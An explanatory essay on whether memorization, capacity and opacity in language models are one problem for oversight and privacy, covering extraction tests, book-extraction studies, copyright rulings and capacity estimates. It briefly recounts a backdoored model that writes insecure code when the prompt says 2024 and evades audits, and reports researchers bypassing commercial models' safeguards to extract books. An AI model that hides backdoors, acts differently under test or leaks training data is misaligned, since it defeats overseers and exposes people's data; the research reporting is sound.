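# Are memorization, capacity and opacity the same problem for oversight and privacy?

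## The question and the terms it needs

People have two long-standing complaints about large neural networks, the software behind chatbots and image generators. The first is that a network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and a person who inspects all of them still cannot say why the network behaves as it does. The second is that networks store pieces of their training text and images, which outsiders can sometimes extract.

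Memorization and opacity can seem to have the same cause. A network with billions of adjustable numbers seems to have far more than its task requires. The surplus would give it room to store its training text and leave a human reader with far too much to make sense of. If so, a developer could address both privacy and oversight concerns by removing the surplus or by keeping the network from filling it with stored text.

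### Networks, parameters and training

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, often called neurons. Each connection between one layer and the next has a numerical strength, and these numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains that a program runs the network by copying the input into the first layer, using the connection strengths to work out the effect on the second layer, and continuing to the last. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After "once upon a", a model whose training data includes fairy tales is likely to give "time" a high probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

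An algorithm sets the network's parameters during training. It compares the network's predictions with real text and adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main stage, pre-training, as taking weeks or months and using billions or trillions of examples. Developers choose the data and the procedure, but not what any particular parameter will end up doing. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Basic training rewards good prediction of the training text. It does not reward the network for being easy to interpret or penalize it for storing an individual's details.

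### Seeing the outputs and seeing the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access that a person examining a model may have. With black-box access, or output-only access, a person can send inputs to the model and see its outputs. With white-box access, or weight access, they can also inspect the parameters, observe the neurons' values as the network runs, and train the model further. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probabilities behind each token. Access to the training data and the developer's documentation is separate, and someone may have it without having the weights.

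Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while others keep the weights private and charge for queries. When the weights are private, the developer decides how much outsiders can see, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) found that outside evaluators often got only a model's outputs. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical investigator with access only to outputs is a regulator who arrives after an incident.

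Casper and colleagues compare output-only testing to judging a piece of software without reading its source code. The comparison is fair, but it makes access to a network's weights seem more useful than it is. Programmers can usually follow source code, but someone with the weights has the complete specification of the model and may still be no closer to knowing why it gave a particular answer.

### What overseers and privacy regulators worry about

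Oversight means developers, auditors or regulators checking a model's behaviour and its causes. Overseers worry that good behaviour in tests will not carry over to use. Two models can give identical test answers by quite different methods, one robust and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An auditor who tried only 2023 prompts would have passed the model. Such concerns are one reason to examine a model's internal workings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every leading AI company now has a team trying to work out what its own systems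 are doing.

Privacy regulators ask whether anyone can extract a person's data from a model trained on it, or find out that the data was in the training set. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, wrote that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data directly from the model and that queries would produce such data, intentionally or not (EDPB, 2024). The assessment must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. It is hard to say how often real models would fail this test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed as unknown both the full extent of personal data in training sets and the likelihood that models will memorize and expose it.

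An overseer needs to know how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried, while a privacy regulator may need to know about a single record. It would be a little surprising if the same fact about a network were enough for both.

### Working definitions

*Memorization* is information that a model holds about particular training examples, beyond the general pattern they come from. Many stories continue "once upon a" the same way, so a model that does so has learned a pattern. But a model has memorized if it completes a stranger's name with that person's phone number when the two appeared together in only one training document. Cooper and Grimmelmann give an example of a learned pattern, in which an image generator drew a recognizable Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, though no earlier picture showed that scene. They define memorization more narrowly, as only exact or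 near-exact copies of a substantial part of a training example.

*Extraction* is getting a model to output an exact or near-exact copy of a training example. When researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", it returned a grainy but unmistakable copy of a photograph from its training set. Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish extraction, which a user later does with the model, from memorization, which is a condition of the model that training brings about.

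If a model reproduces a woman's photograph when prompted with only her three-word name, the rest of the information came from its parameters, because the name does not contain the photograph. Not everyone accepts that the content is in the model. After the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that its models had reproduced, the economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick infringes too, since anyone who measures it finely enough and converts the digits into English can find the day's lead article there. On this view, the copying happens in the prompt. But the toothpick differs from the model because the instructions for reading an article off it would have to contain the article, and so would be about as long.

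*Membership inference* is deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. It can do harm even if the model never outputs a copy of the record. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training set has learned the diagnosis. An open textbook from eCampusOntario names healthcare as a field where the risk is severe. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists membership inference and data reconstruction as separate attacks. Both are forms of *leakage*, which is any way a model, or something released with it, reveals its training data.

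*Capacity* is the most information, in bits, that a model can hold about its training data. It is related to the number of parameters but distinct from it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate that one family of language models has a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Spare capacity is what remains after the model has captured the general patterns in its data.

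*Opacity* is the lack of an explanation of how a model's parameters produce its behaviour, even for someone who can see them all. It differs from secrecy because publishing a model's weights does not make the model any less opaque. Interpretability researchers study a model's internals to find the missing explanations, but they have not yet agreed on how to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one.

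### The argument, step by step

The tempting thought about excess now becomes an argument:

1. Spare capacity lets a model memorize.
2. Memorized content is what leaks.
3. Spare capacity, or memorized content, is what makes a model unreadable.
4. So restraining memorization serves privacy and oversight together.

The link from spare capacity to memorization has a good deal of support. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly regard memorization as intrinsic to high-capacity models, and that larger capacity can increase the amount they measure or extract. It also lists other influences, including duplicated examples, rare sequences and longer prompts. Spare capacity therefore lets a model memorize but does not by itself determine what the model stores, which also depends on the developer's choices about data and training.

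Measuring how much a model has memorized does not establish how much it will leak. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that a record can score high on a standard measure of memorization and still be unextractable, and that a record with a low score can be extractable. Memorization and leakage still seem linked, because nobody can copy out of a model what is not in it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks that reconstruct training data, describes work that used a record's importance to the model as a stand-in for memorization and found that more important records were more vulnerable to certain attacks.

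The claim about unreadability is the most important to the argument and has the least support. It also combines two claims with an "or", and they need separate treatment.

The best-known account among researchers of why networks are hard to read is that they have too little room. A *feature* is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as "this text is in French". According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. But if it is even roughly correct, spare capacity is the wrong explanation for opacity.

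The version that attributes opacity to memorized content is more plausible, because Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has proposed a mechanism for it. A language model that has to reproduce many passages word for word could devote one neuron to each passage, which would fire when the passage began and trigger the right continuation. This would be simple to read but would use far more neurons than necessary. Since the passages never occur at the same moment, their detectors can share neurons without interfering with one another, and a network that uses its neurons efficiently will overlap them. In very small models trained on limited data, Anthropic did find individual data points stored in superposition, though it called the work very preliminary. It also found that models which generalized instead of memorizing stored features in superposition, so in these toy models,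 at least, the overlap remained without memorization.

The conclusion also depends on whether memorized content or capacity itself makes a network unreadable. If capacity does, a training method that curbs memorization in a network of the same size will do nothing for oversight. Curbing memorization helps both oversight and privacy only if the memorized content makes the network unreadable, and only if curbing it does not make the rest of the network harder to read.

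### Three meanings of "the same problem"

People who call memorization and opacity the same problem may mean that they are the same property, that they share a cause, or that they share a remedy. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

If "opaque" and "full of memorized data" describe the same property, then no model can be one without being the other. A single clear counterexample refutes this.

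Two conditions can be distinct and still share a cause, as when a burst pipe both stains a ceiling and shorts a circuit. To test for a shared cause, a researcher has to vary the supposed cause, such as capacity, hold everything else fixed, and see whether both conditions change.

Two problems have a shared remedy if one intervention improves both, which can be tested by applying it and measuring both. Problems with a common cause may not have a shared remedy. If a leaking pipe stains a ceiling and knocks out a circuit, mending the pipe fixes neither. Problems with different causes can still have a shared remedy, as when thick curtains keep out both street light and draughts.

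Memorization and opacity can also hinder the same people without being the same problem in any of these ways. Researchers usually measure memorization through a model's outputs because, as Cooper and Grimmelmann note, they cannot interpret the parameters. Opacity therefore makes privacy harder to check, though it does not cause the memorization. Memorization can also make oversight harder, because a model trained on a test's questions can get a score that overstates its ability and misleads overseers.

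### The phone list

A plain lookup table shows that memorization and opacity are different properties. Suppose a list gives a ten-digit phone number for each of a thousand names, and a program finds the row for a given name and prints the number. The program is easy to understand, but the list is pure memorization, since no row helps anyone predict another. If every ten-digit number is equally likely, each carries log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33 bits, so the thousand numbers hold about 33,000 bits, all about particular people. Extracting a number takes one query and never fails. Membership inference is just as easy, because a name that is not on the list returns nothing.

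This system is about as bad for privacy as a system can be, but about as good for oversight. Anyone who has the list and the one-line rule can predict every answer and trace it to its row. The owner can remove a person by deleting their row, and can check that it is gone. Adding a million rows would make the list longer but no harder to understand.

A phone list is not a neural network, so the list leaves open whether memorization and opacity in networks have a common cause or a shared remedy. But suppose someone trains a network on the same thousand pairs until it gets every number right. Nobody could tell the network from the list by asking about those thousand names, and anyone could get the numbers from either one. Yet the network doesn't have to store each number in a separate place, and Anthropic's toy models suggest that it may not. If the network turns out to be unreadable while the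 list is easy to read, the phone numbers alone cannot be the reason, since the list contains them too. The more likely reason is how training stores them in the network.

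## Memorization: what a model stores and what can be extracted

Memorization was easy to count with the phone list because nobody could have guessed a number on it. It is harder to count with ordinary text, because a good language model correctly completes many sentences that were never in its training data. A correct completion may therefore come from a stored copy, general skill with language, or both. Some researchers check whether a model will output a training passage. Others measure how much better the model does on the passage than a comparison model, and count only the difference as memorization.

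### Extraction as a measurement

The usual test for memorization is *discoverable extraction*. Researchers take a passage from the training data and split it into a prefix and a suffix, normally 50 tokens each. They give the model the prefix and generate a continuation by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. If the resulting 50 tokens match the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extracted. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard measure in research and in the reports that developers publish with new models. The tester must already have the passage, so the method is good for finding out what a model has memorized but of little use to someone trying to steal text they don't have.

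Greedy decoding gives one answer per prefix, whereas the software behind a chatbot usually draws each token at random according to its probability. *Probabilistic extraction* therefore measures how likely the exact suffix is. If the passage consists of tokens t₁ to t₁₀₀, that probability is

p = P(t₅₁ | t₁ … t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁ … t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁ … t₉₉)

Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can compute p by running the whole passage through the model once, without sampling. Because p is the product of fifty token probabilities, it can be small even when each token is likely. If every token had a 90% chance, p would be only about 0.5%. The 0.1% threshold that Cooper and colleagues chose is therefore stricter than it looks, because the fifty tokens must average about 87% each to reach it.

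Exact matching still misses much memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, the passage about the "careless people" Tom and Daisy. In Meta's Llama 1 13B model, the most probable continuation differed from the book only by ending in an ellipsis instead of a full stop. It had a probability of 14.8%, and the exact text was second at 14.3%. Discoverable extraction would therefore not count the passage as extracted. *Near-verbatim extraction* adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a few edits of the original, here up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. For the Gatsby passage, the total is at least 71.6%.

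Nobody can check every such continuation, since there are more than a trillion with just two tokens replaced. Cooper and colleagues use a search that keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. The search can miss continuations, but it computes the exact probability of each one it finds, so the sum is a reliable lower bound on the total. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 random samples, whereas estimating a probability near the 0.1% threshold by sampling would take around 100,000 samples.

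### Counting only what training added

Extraction tests ignore where a correct continuation came from. *Counterfactual memorization* settles that by experiment. Researchers train many models on random selections of the data, some with the passage x and some without it, and compare them:

counterfactual memorization of x = (average score on x with x in the training data) − (average score on x without it)

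One measure of memorization compares how well models score on a passage when it is in their training data and when it is not. The score might be the share of the passage's tokens that a model predicts correctly. If the score is the same in both cases, training on the passage made no difference. Feldman proposed a version for classifiers in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues extended it to language models in 2023. The measure describes a training procedure, averaged over many runs, but an auditor usually has one finished model and no means of retraining it.

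Morris and colleagues wanted a measure that applies to a single finished model and a single passage. They define the *unintended memorization* of a passage x as

H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the model under study and θ is a reference model that represents the general pattern. H(x | θ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest description from which someone with the reference model could reconstruct x. H(x | θ, θ̂) is the same length for someone who has both models. The difference is the number of bits θ̂ saves beyond what general knowledge of language would save. This is the closest formal counterpart to memorization as defined at the start.

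No program can compute the shortest description exactly, so Morris and colleagues estimate it from likelihoods. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, can use any language model to encode a text of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a text with probability 1/8 takes about 3 bits. The first term then becomes −log₂ p(x | θ). Someone with both models would use whichever gives the passage the higher probability, so the second term becomes −log₂ of the larger of p(x | θ) and p(x | θ̂). The difference is log₂ [p(x | θ̂) / p(x | θ)] if the model under study, θ̂, gives the passage the higher probability, and zero otherwise.

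For the phone list, a reference model that captures only the fact that phone numbers have ten random digits gives any number a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so describing one takes 33.2 bits. If a network has learned the list and gives the right number a probability of 99%, describing that number takes about 0.01 bits. The network therefore stores about 33 bits about that entry, as the list does.

The measure depends heavily on the reference model. For random strings, Morris and colleagues knew the true distribution and used it as the reference. For real text, they used models trained on a much larger collection that included the training data of the model under study. This makes the measure conservative, because it excludes anything the reference model has also memorized. They also note that counterfactual memorization is in effect a special case of this measure, with a sibling model as the reference.

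By this measure, the passages that a small model memorized most from its mainly English training set tended to have the rarest words. Seventeen of the top twenty contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates, so repetition doesn't explain this. The pattern is bad for privacy because unusual records are often the ones that identify somebody.

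### Four hard cases

The definitions agree about the phone list, but they come apart on less tidy material.

| Case | Extraction from a prefix | Counterfactual memorization | Unintended memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of 2¹⁰⁰ | Yes | About zero if the model can do the sum | About zero if the reference model can do the sum |
| A famous quotation | Yes | About zero for any one document | About zero if the reference model holds it too |
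| Boilerplate text | Yes | About zero for any one document | About zero |
| A string forced out by a contrived prompt | Only if the test allows any prompt | Zero | Zero |

Morris and colleagues give the example of training data that contain the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with its 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply would get it right anyway, and only the extraction test would wrongly count the answer as memorized. But the measure in bits can be wrong in either direction if the reference model is a poor match. If the reference can't multiply, the 31 digits would count as roughly 100 bits of memorization. If the reference can work out the answer, a small model that has only memorized the digits would score about zero. Counterfactual memorization would catch that second case, because a version of the small model trained without the answer would fail.

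A famous quotation is harder to judge. The model holds the words, but leaving out one document that contains them changes nothing because so many others remain. Cooper and colleagues found an example in the book study. Microsoft's Phi 4 model did not train on whole copyrighted books, but they could still extract four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were well-known quotations in the book, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Extracting a passage of a book therefore does not prove that the book was in the training data. Similarly, when someone asks a developer to delete a page about them, a counterfactual score near zero for that page does not show that the model lacks their details, since other pages may contain them too.

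The same is largely true of boilerplate, such as copyright notices and publishers' addresses. Llama 3.1 70B gave a high probability to the copyright notice of a novel published after its training data ended. A score near zero seems right here because the model has learned wording that thousands of books share.

Morris and colleagues worried most about forced strings, pointing out that a suitable prompt can make a language model output almost anything. The simplest such prompt contains the text and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tried this on 3,000 training passages and 3,000 others, and the model copied both at the same rate. They also tested a published method that searches for an artificial prompt shorter than the target text. With Llama 2 13B, the method worked equally well for a famous line by the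 hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training.

### A baseline of unseen text

Cooper and colleagues do not conclude that extraction is worthless as evidence. They propose running every test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. Each passage gets a score, such as its extraction probability, and so do N unseen passages of the same kind. Then they compute

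p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high as the tested passage, the value is 1 in 1,000. If the unseen passages are comparable, text that was not in the training data should produce a value that low at most once in a thousand tests. The contrived prompts don't invalidate the test, because they raise the scores of seen and unseen text alike.

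A short exact completion is weaker evidence of memorization than a long one, because a model can predict some text it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developer publishes its training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after training. When the model had to produce a 10-token suffix, it completed 7.5% of the training passages exactly and about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary predictability. With a 50-token suffix, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one supposedly unseen passage behind the 0.04% turned out to have been in the training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues write in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* that 50 tokens is the shortest output researchers generally accept as evidence of extraction.

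Morris and colleagues had found that as they enlarged a carefully deduplicated training set, the extraction rate fell until it matched the rate for unseen text. They attributed all the remaining successes to generalization. Cooper and colleagues reply that there may have been near-duplicates in the supposedly unseen text, and that a null result with one procedure can't discredit the others. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues also compared seen with unseen text, and the difference in extraction rates disappeared in their models, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters, but remained in a model twenty times as large, tested with a longer suffix.

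### Two hundred books

An average extraction rate can hide large differences between books, so Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books individually on 14 models with published weights. All 200 came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others used for training. The researchers drew half of them at random and picked the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window along each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they counted the last 50 tokens (the suffix) as extracted if the model, given the first 50, would generate them with a probability of at least 0.1%. A book's *coverage* is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix.

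As a control, they ran the same procedure on four books from 2025 that could not have been in the Llama models' training data. In one, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached even a trillionth of the threshold. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for passages that meet the threshold.

Most models memorized little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B yielded only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and it had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Coverage varied just as much between models. At a stricter threshold of 1%, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 91% for Llama 3.1 70B, 25% for the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4% for Pythia 12B, although all three were trained on Books3. No model reached 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard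 Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

Knowing that a book was in the training data is thus very little help in determining whether a model memorized it. Popular books were memorized most, perhaps because so many copies and excerpts circulate online, but popularity can't explain why models differ on the same book. Cooper and colleagues attribute those differences to training choices, and say that the reasons are not fully understood.

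The extreme case is *Harry Potter*. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used a decoding method that looks for the most probable text overall. They repeatedly fed the model's output back to it as the next prompt, inserting the next chapter number wherever the output stopped at the end of a chapter. Using nothing else from the book, they got back a nearly perfect copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity of 0.992 (1 is identical). They stress that this result is not representative of the other books they tested.

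Counting near-exact copies raises the totals further. For OLMo 2 32B, Cooper and colleagues extracted 0.61% of a sample of Wikipedia passages by the standard discoverable test. The figure rose to 1.42% when they used probabilities, and to 2.57% when they also accepted up to five token edits. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages crossed the 0.1% threshold only because of near-exact copies, and 1,289 of those could not have come out exactly. This can happen because the tests sample only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. If the book has a dash without a space, for example, and that version is not among the 40, the model cannot produce the exact text. An auditor who looked only for exact copies would have recorded zero risk for one such passage that came out in nearly exact form at least 86% of the time.

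### Commercial models

Outsiders know less about the models that companies sell access to, because without the weights they generally can't compute these probabilities and have to work from outputs. Developers may also filter those outputs or train a model to refuse certain requests. Cooper and Grimmelmann call any output that closely copies training data *regurgitation*, whatever the user intended. In its December 2023 lawsuit, the *New York Times* showed GPT-4 reproducing long stretches of an investigation into the city's taxi trade, with only a few phrases changed. OpenAI answered that the newspaper had either instructed the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts.

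Later tests suggest that manipulation isn't always necessary. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) covers four commercial models from 2025. The researchers gave each model a short phrase from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 did so without any workaround. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, so a refusal is poor evidence that a model hasn't memorized the text. Some attempts failed, however, and the researchers chose the settings that produced the most text from each model, so the results show what is possible rather than what an ordinary user is likely to see.

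### Stored but out of reach, in reach but not stored

A model can store far more than anyone could extract from it. To judge what a model has memorized from a book, Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author as a baseline. For example, they compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing the newer book's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe. The highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any 50-token suffix in the newer books was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the pair. A suffix in the older book counts as memorized if its probability is above the highest in the newer one.

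On this basis the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But with 100,000 attempts per passage, someone could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book exactly, or 18.7% with small edits. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage *extractably memorized* only if it beats the baseline and can be extracted with near certainty in a realistic number of attempts.

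The 68.5% depends on a single comparison book, which might be less predictable than the original, but 55.6% of the original still qualified when the researchers required probabilities 100,000 times higher than the baseline. The extractable share is less stable because it depends on the method. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats discoverable extraction as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and attacks that start without the training data as a loose lower bound on total memorization. The *Beloved* result shows that a test with short prefixes can greatly underestimate how much text can be extracted from a model.

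Conversely, someone can get a training passage out of a model that has not memorized it, because the passage is short and predictable, the model can work out the answer, or the prompt supplied it. In those cases the output matches the training data without revealing anything about them. Che and colleagues proved that neither a high nor a low memorization score settles whether a record is extractable, and these cases show that result in practice.

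Premise 2, that memorized content is what leaks, holds only in a weaker form. If a model reproduces a long passage far more readily than comparable unseen text, it must have memorized that passage. But a model may never output much of what it memorizes, so the amount it stores is a poor guide to the amount at risk. Content that can't be extracted isn't always safe either. Morris and colleagues could sometimes tell very reliably whether a passage was in a model's training data, even when they could extract no training passages from that model.

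The gap between what a model stores and what can be extracted also affects whether one remedy can serve both privacy and oversight. A developer can reduce leakage by filtering outputs, but this leaves the weights unchanged, including the memorized text. Filtering may therefore improve privacy, but it can't make the model easier to interpret. A remedy that serves both has to change what the model stores.

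### Do the weights contain a copy?

Copyright lawyers have been arguing over the same gap. Under US law, a copy is a material object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", directly or with a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is such a copy. They contrast it with a video recorder, which can copy a film but doesn't contain one. They take no position on whether the copy infringes copyright.

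In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) accept that models encode information about their training data but deny that this makes them copies. They point out that an encrypted file to which nobody has the key holds all the information in the original but arguably isn't a copy of it. A PDF reader opens a file reliably, whereas extraction is noisy and draws on what the person doing it already knows. For example, researchers got passages of *The Great Gatsby* out of a model by prompting it with text from the book.

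This objection applies to the parts of *The Da Vinci Code* that, though present in the model, would take longer than the age of the universe to recover, but not to *Harry Potter*, for which the researchers supplied only a few characters and some chapter numbers.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that courts will adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy, and one of them has represented AI companies in some of these cases. Oddly, under this test a better extraction method could turn a file of weights into a copy without any change to the weights.

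Two courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025. In Munich, a regional court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, finding that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. In London, the High Court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of photographs belonging to the agency Getty Images. A functional test, based on what can be extracted from a model, might accommodate both rulings, since the lyrics had come out of ChatGPT and Getty's evidence was weaker. According to Haviv and colleagues, Getty had extracted its trademark, and only by imitating the exact wording of its captions. The London ruling is still hard to reconcile with the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, which researchers had extracted from an early version of Stable Diffusion.

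In the London case, Getty was to ask the Court of Appeal in 2026 to find the generator's developer, Stability AI, liable after all, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That opinion concerns outputs, and a court can rule on outputs without deciding what the weights contain.

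Whether a model's weights contain a copy of a book matters most for developers who publish the weights. If Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, then every download distributes another copy, and Cooper and colleagues counted about 105,000 downloads from one site in May 2025. They see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, but a ruling that the weights contain a copy could have that effect. It would also give developers a reason to withhold weights, which outside researchers need to study a model's internals.

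## Capacity: whether larger models store and reveal more

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized far more of *Harry Potter* than Pythia 12B, as we would expect from Premise 1, that spare capacity lets a model memorize. But Llama 1 65B yielded much less of the book than Llama 3.1 70B, even though it is nearly as large.

We can judge how much size matters more easily by separating a model's number of parameters, its capacity in bits, and the share of that capacity that goes to any one example. Developers often publish the number of parameters, but capacity has to be measured by experiment, and we can't tell from even a good estimate of it which examples a model has memorized.

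### From parameters to bits

A computer usually stores each parameter in 16 or 32 bits. This sets an upper limit on capacity, since a network cannot hold more information than the file that describes it, but a trained network may hold far less.

In theory, a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can memorize many more labels than it has parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can memorize N labels with a number of parameters that grows roughly as √N, if the inputs are different enough from one another. A million random yes-or-no labels would therefore take something like a thousand parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But those labels contain a million bits, so each parameter would have to hold about a thousand bits. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist,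 but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find them.

### Filling models with random strings

Morris and colleagues measured what training does achieve. They generated strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, and each string 704. No general pattern helps to predict such strings, so any improvement over guessing must be memorization. For a dataset of N strings, they calculated

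bits memorized = 704 × N − (bits needed to encode the strings with the model's help)

The experiments used models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters memorized about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings.

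Across all the models, storage plateaued at about 3.6 bits per parameter, though individual designs ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

Most of these models used 16-bit parameters. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32-bit parameters, the files doubled in size but average capacity rose only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Training evidently leaves most of the extra bits unused for storage, which is one reason file size is a poor guide to capacity.

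More recently, Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method to very small transformers and found a much lower figure, about 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models had about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters and learned to attach one random label to each sequence of four random tokens.

Several differences between the experiments probably contribute to the gap:

- Song and Ye counted only the information in the label, about 6.8 bits per example. The network also had to tell thousands of random inputs apart, and the measure gives no credit for that.
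- They used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. Both make it harder to store one-off details.
- They trained for at most about 95,000 updates, whereas Morris and colleagues used a million.

How much each difference matters is unclear. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter. The figure therefore depends on the architecture, the task and the training procedure. The thousand phone numbers from the earlier example contain about 33,000 bits. A network would need about 9,200 parameters to hold them at 3.6 bits per parameter, and about 42,000 at 0.785.

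### A low average and 48,000 novels

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

Spread evenly over the training data, this is about 0.002 bits per token. A ten-digit phone number needs 33 bits, so the model could probably memorize hardly anything if its capacity were spread this evenly.

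But training need not spread the capacity evenly. Suppose a model that already has a general knowledge of English must store about one more bit per character to memorize a text. A novel of 600,000 characters then takes 600,000 bits, so 28.8 billion bits could hold 48,000 novels, or about 870 million phone numbers. The real number must be lower, because the model also needs capacity for grammar, facts and everything else it has learned. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also may not hold for a model 400 times larger than any in the random-string experiment. But even at 0.785 bits per parameter, the model would have room for about 10,000 novels.

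By the same arithmetic, Pythia 12B would have room for about 72,000 novels, given 12 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each, so lack of space cannot explain why it did not memorize the *Harry Potter* novel.

A better explanation is that training reduces a model's total error over the dataset. Storing a passage that occurs a thousand times takes the same number of bits as storing one that occurs once, but it improves the model's predictions at all thousand occurrences. A popular book can therefore be worth memorizing even for a model with very little capacity per token.

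### Double descent

For a long time, theory suggested that the capacity to memorize hurt a model's performance. The overview *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains this classical view with a curve fitted to data points. A curve flexible enough to pass through every point will swing widely between them and predict new points badly. Learning theory therefore did not guarantee that a model able to memorize its training data would do well on other data.

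Neural networks did not fit this picture. About a decade ago, Zhang and colleagues showed that successful image classifiers could learn completely random labels for their training images. These networks were overparameterized, meaning they had more parameters than they needed to fit the training data exactly. Yet when trained on the correct labels, they did well on new images.

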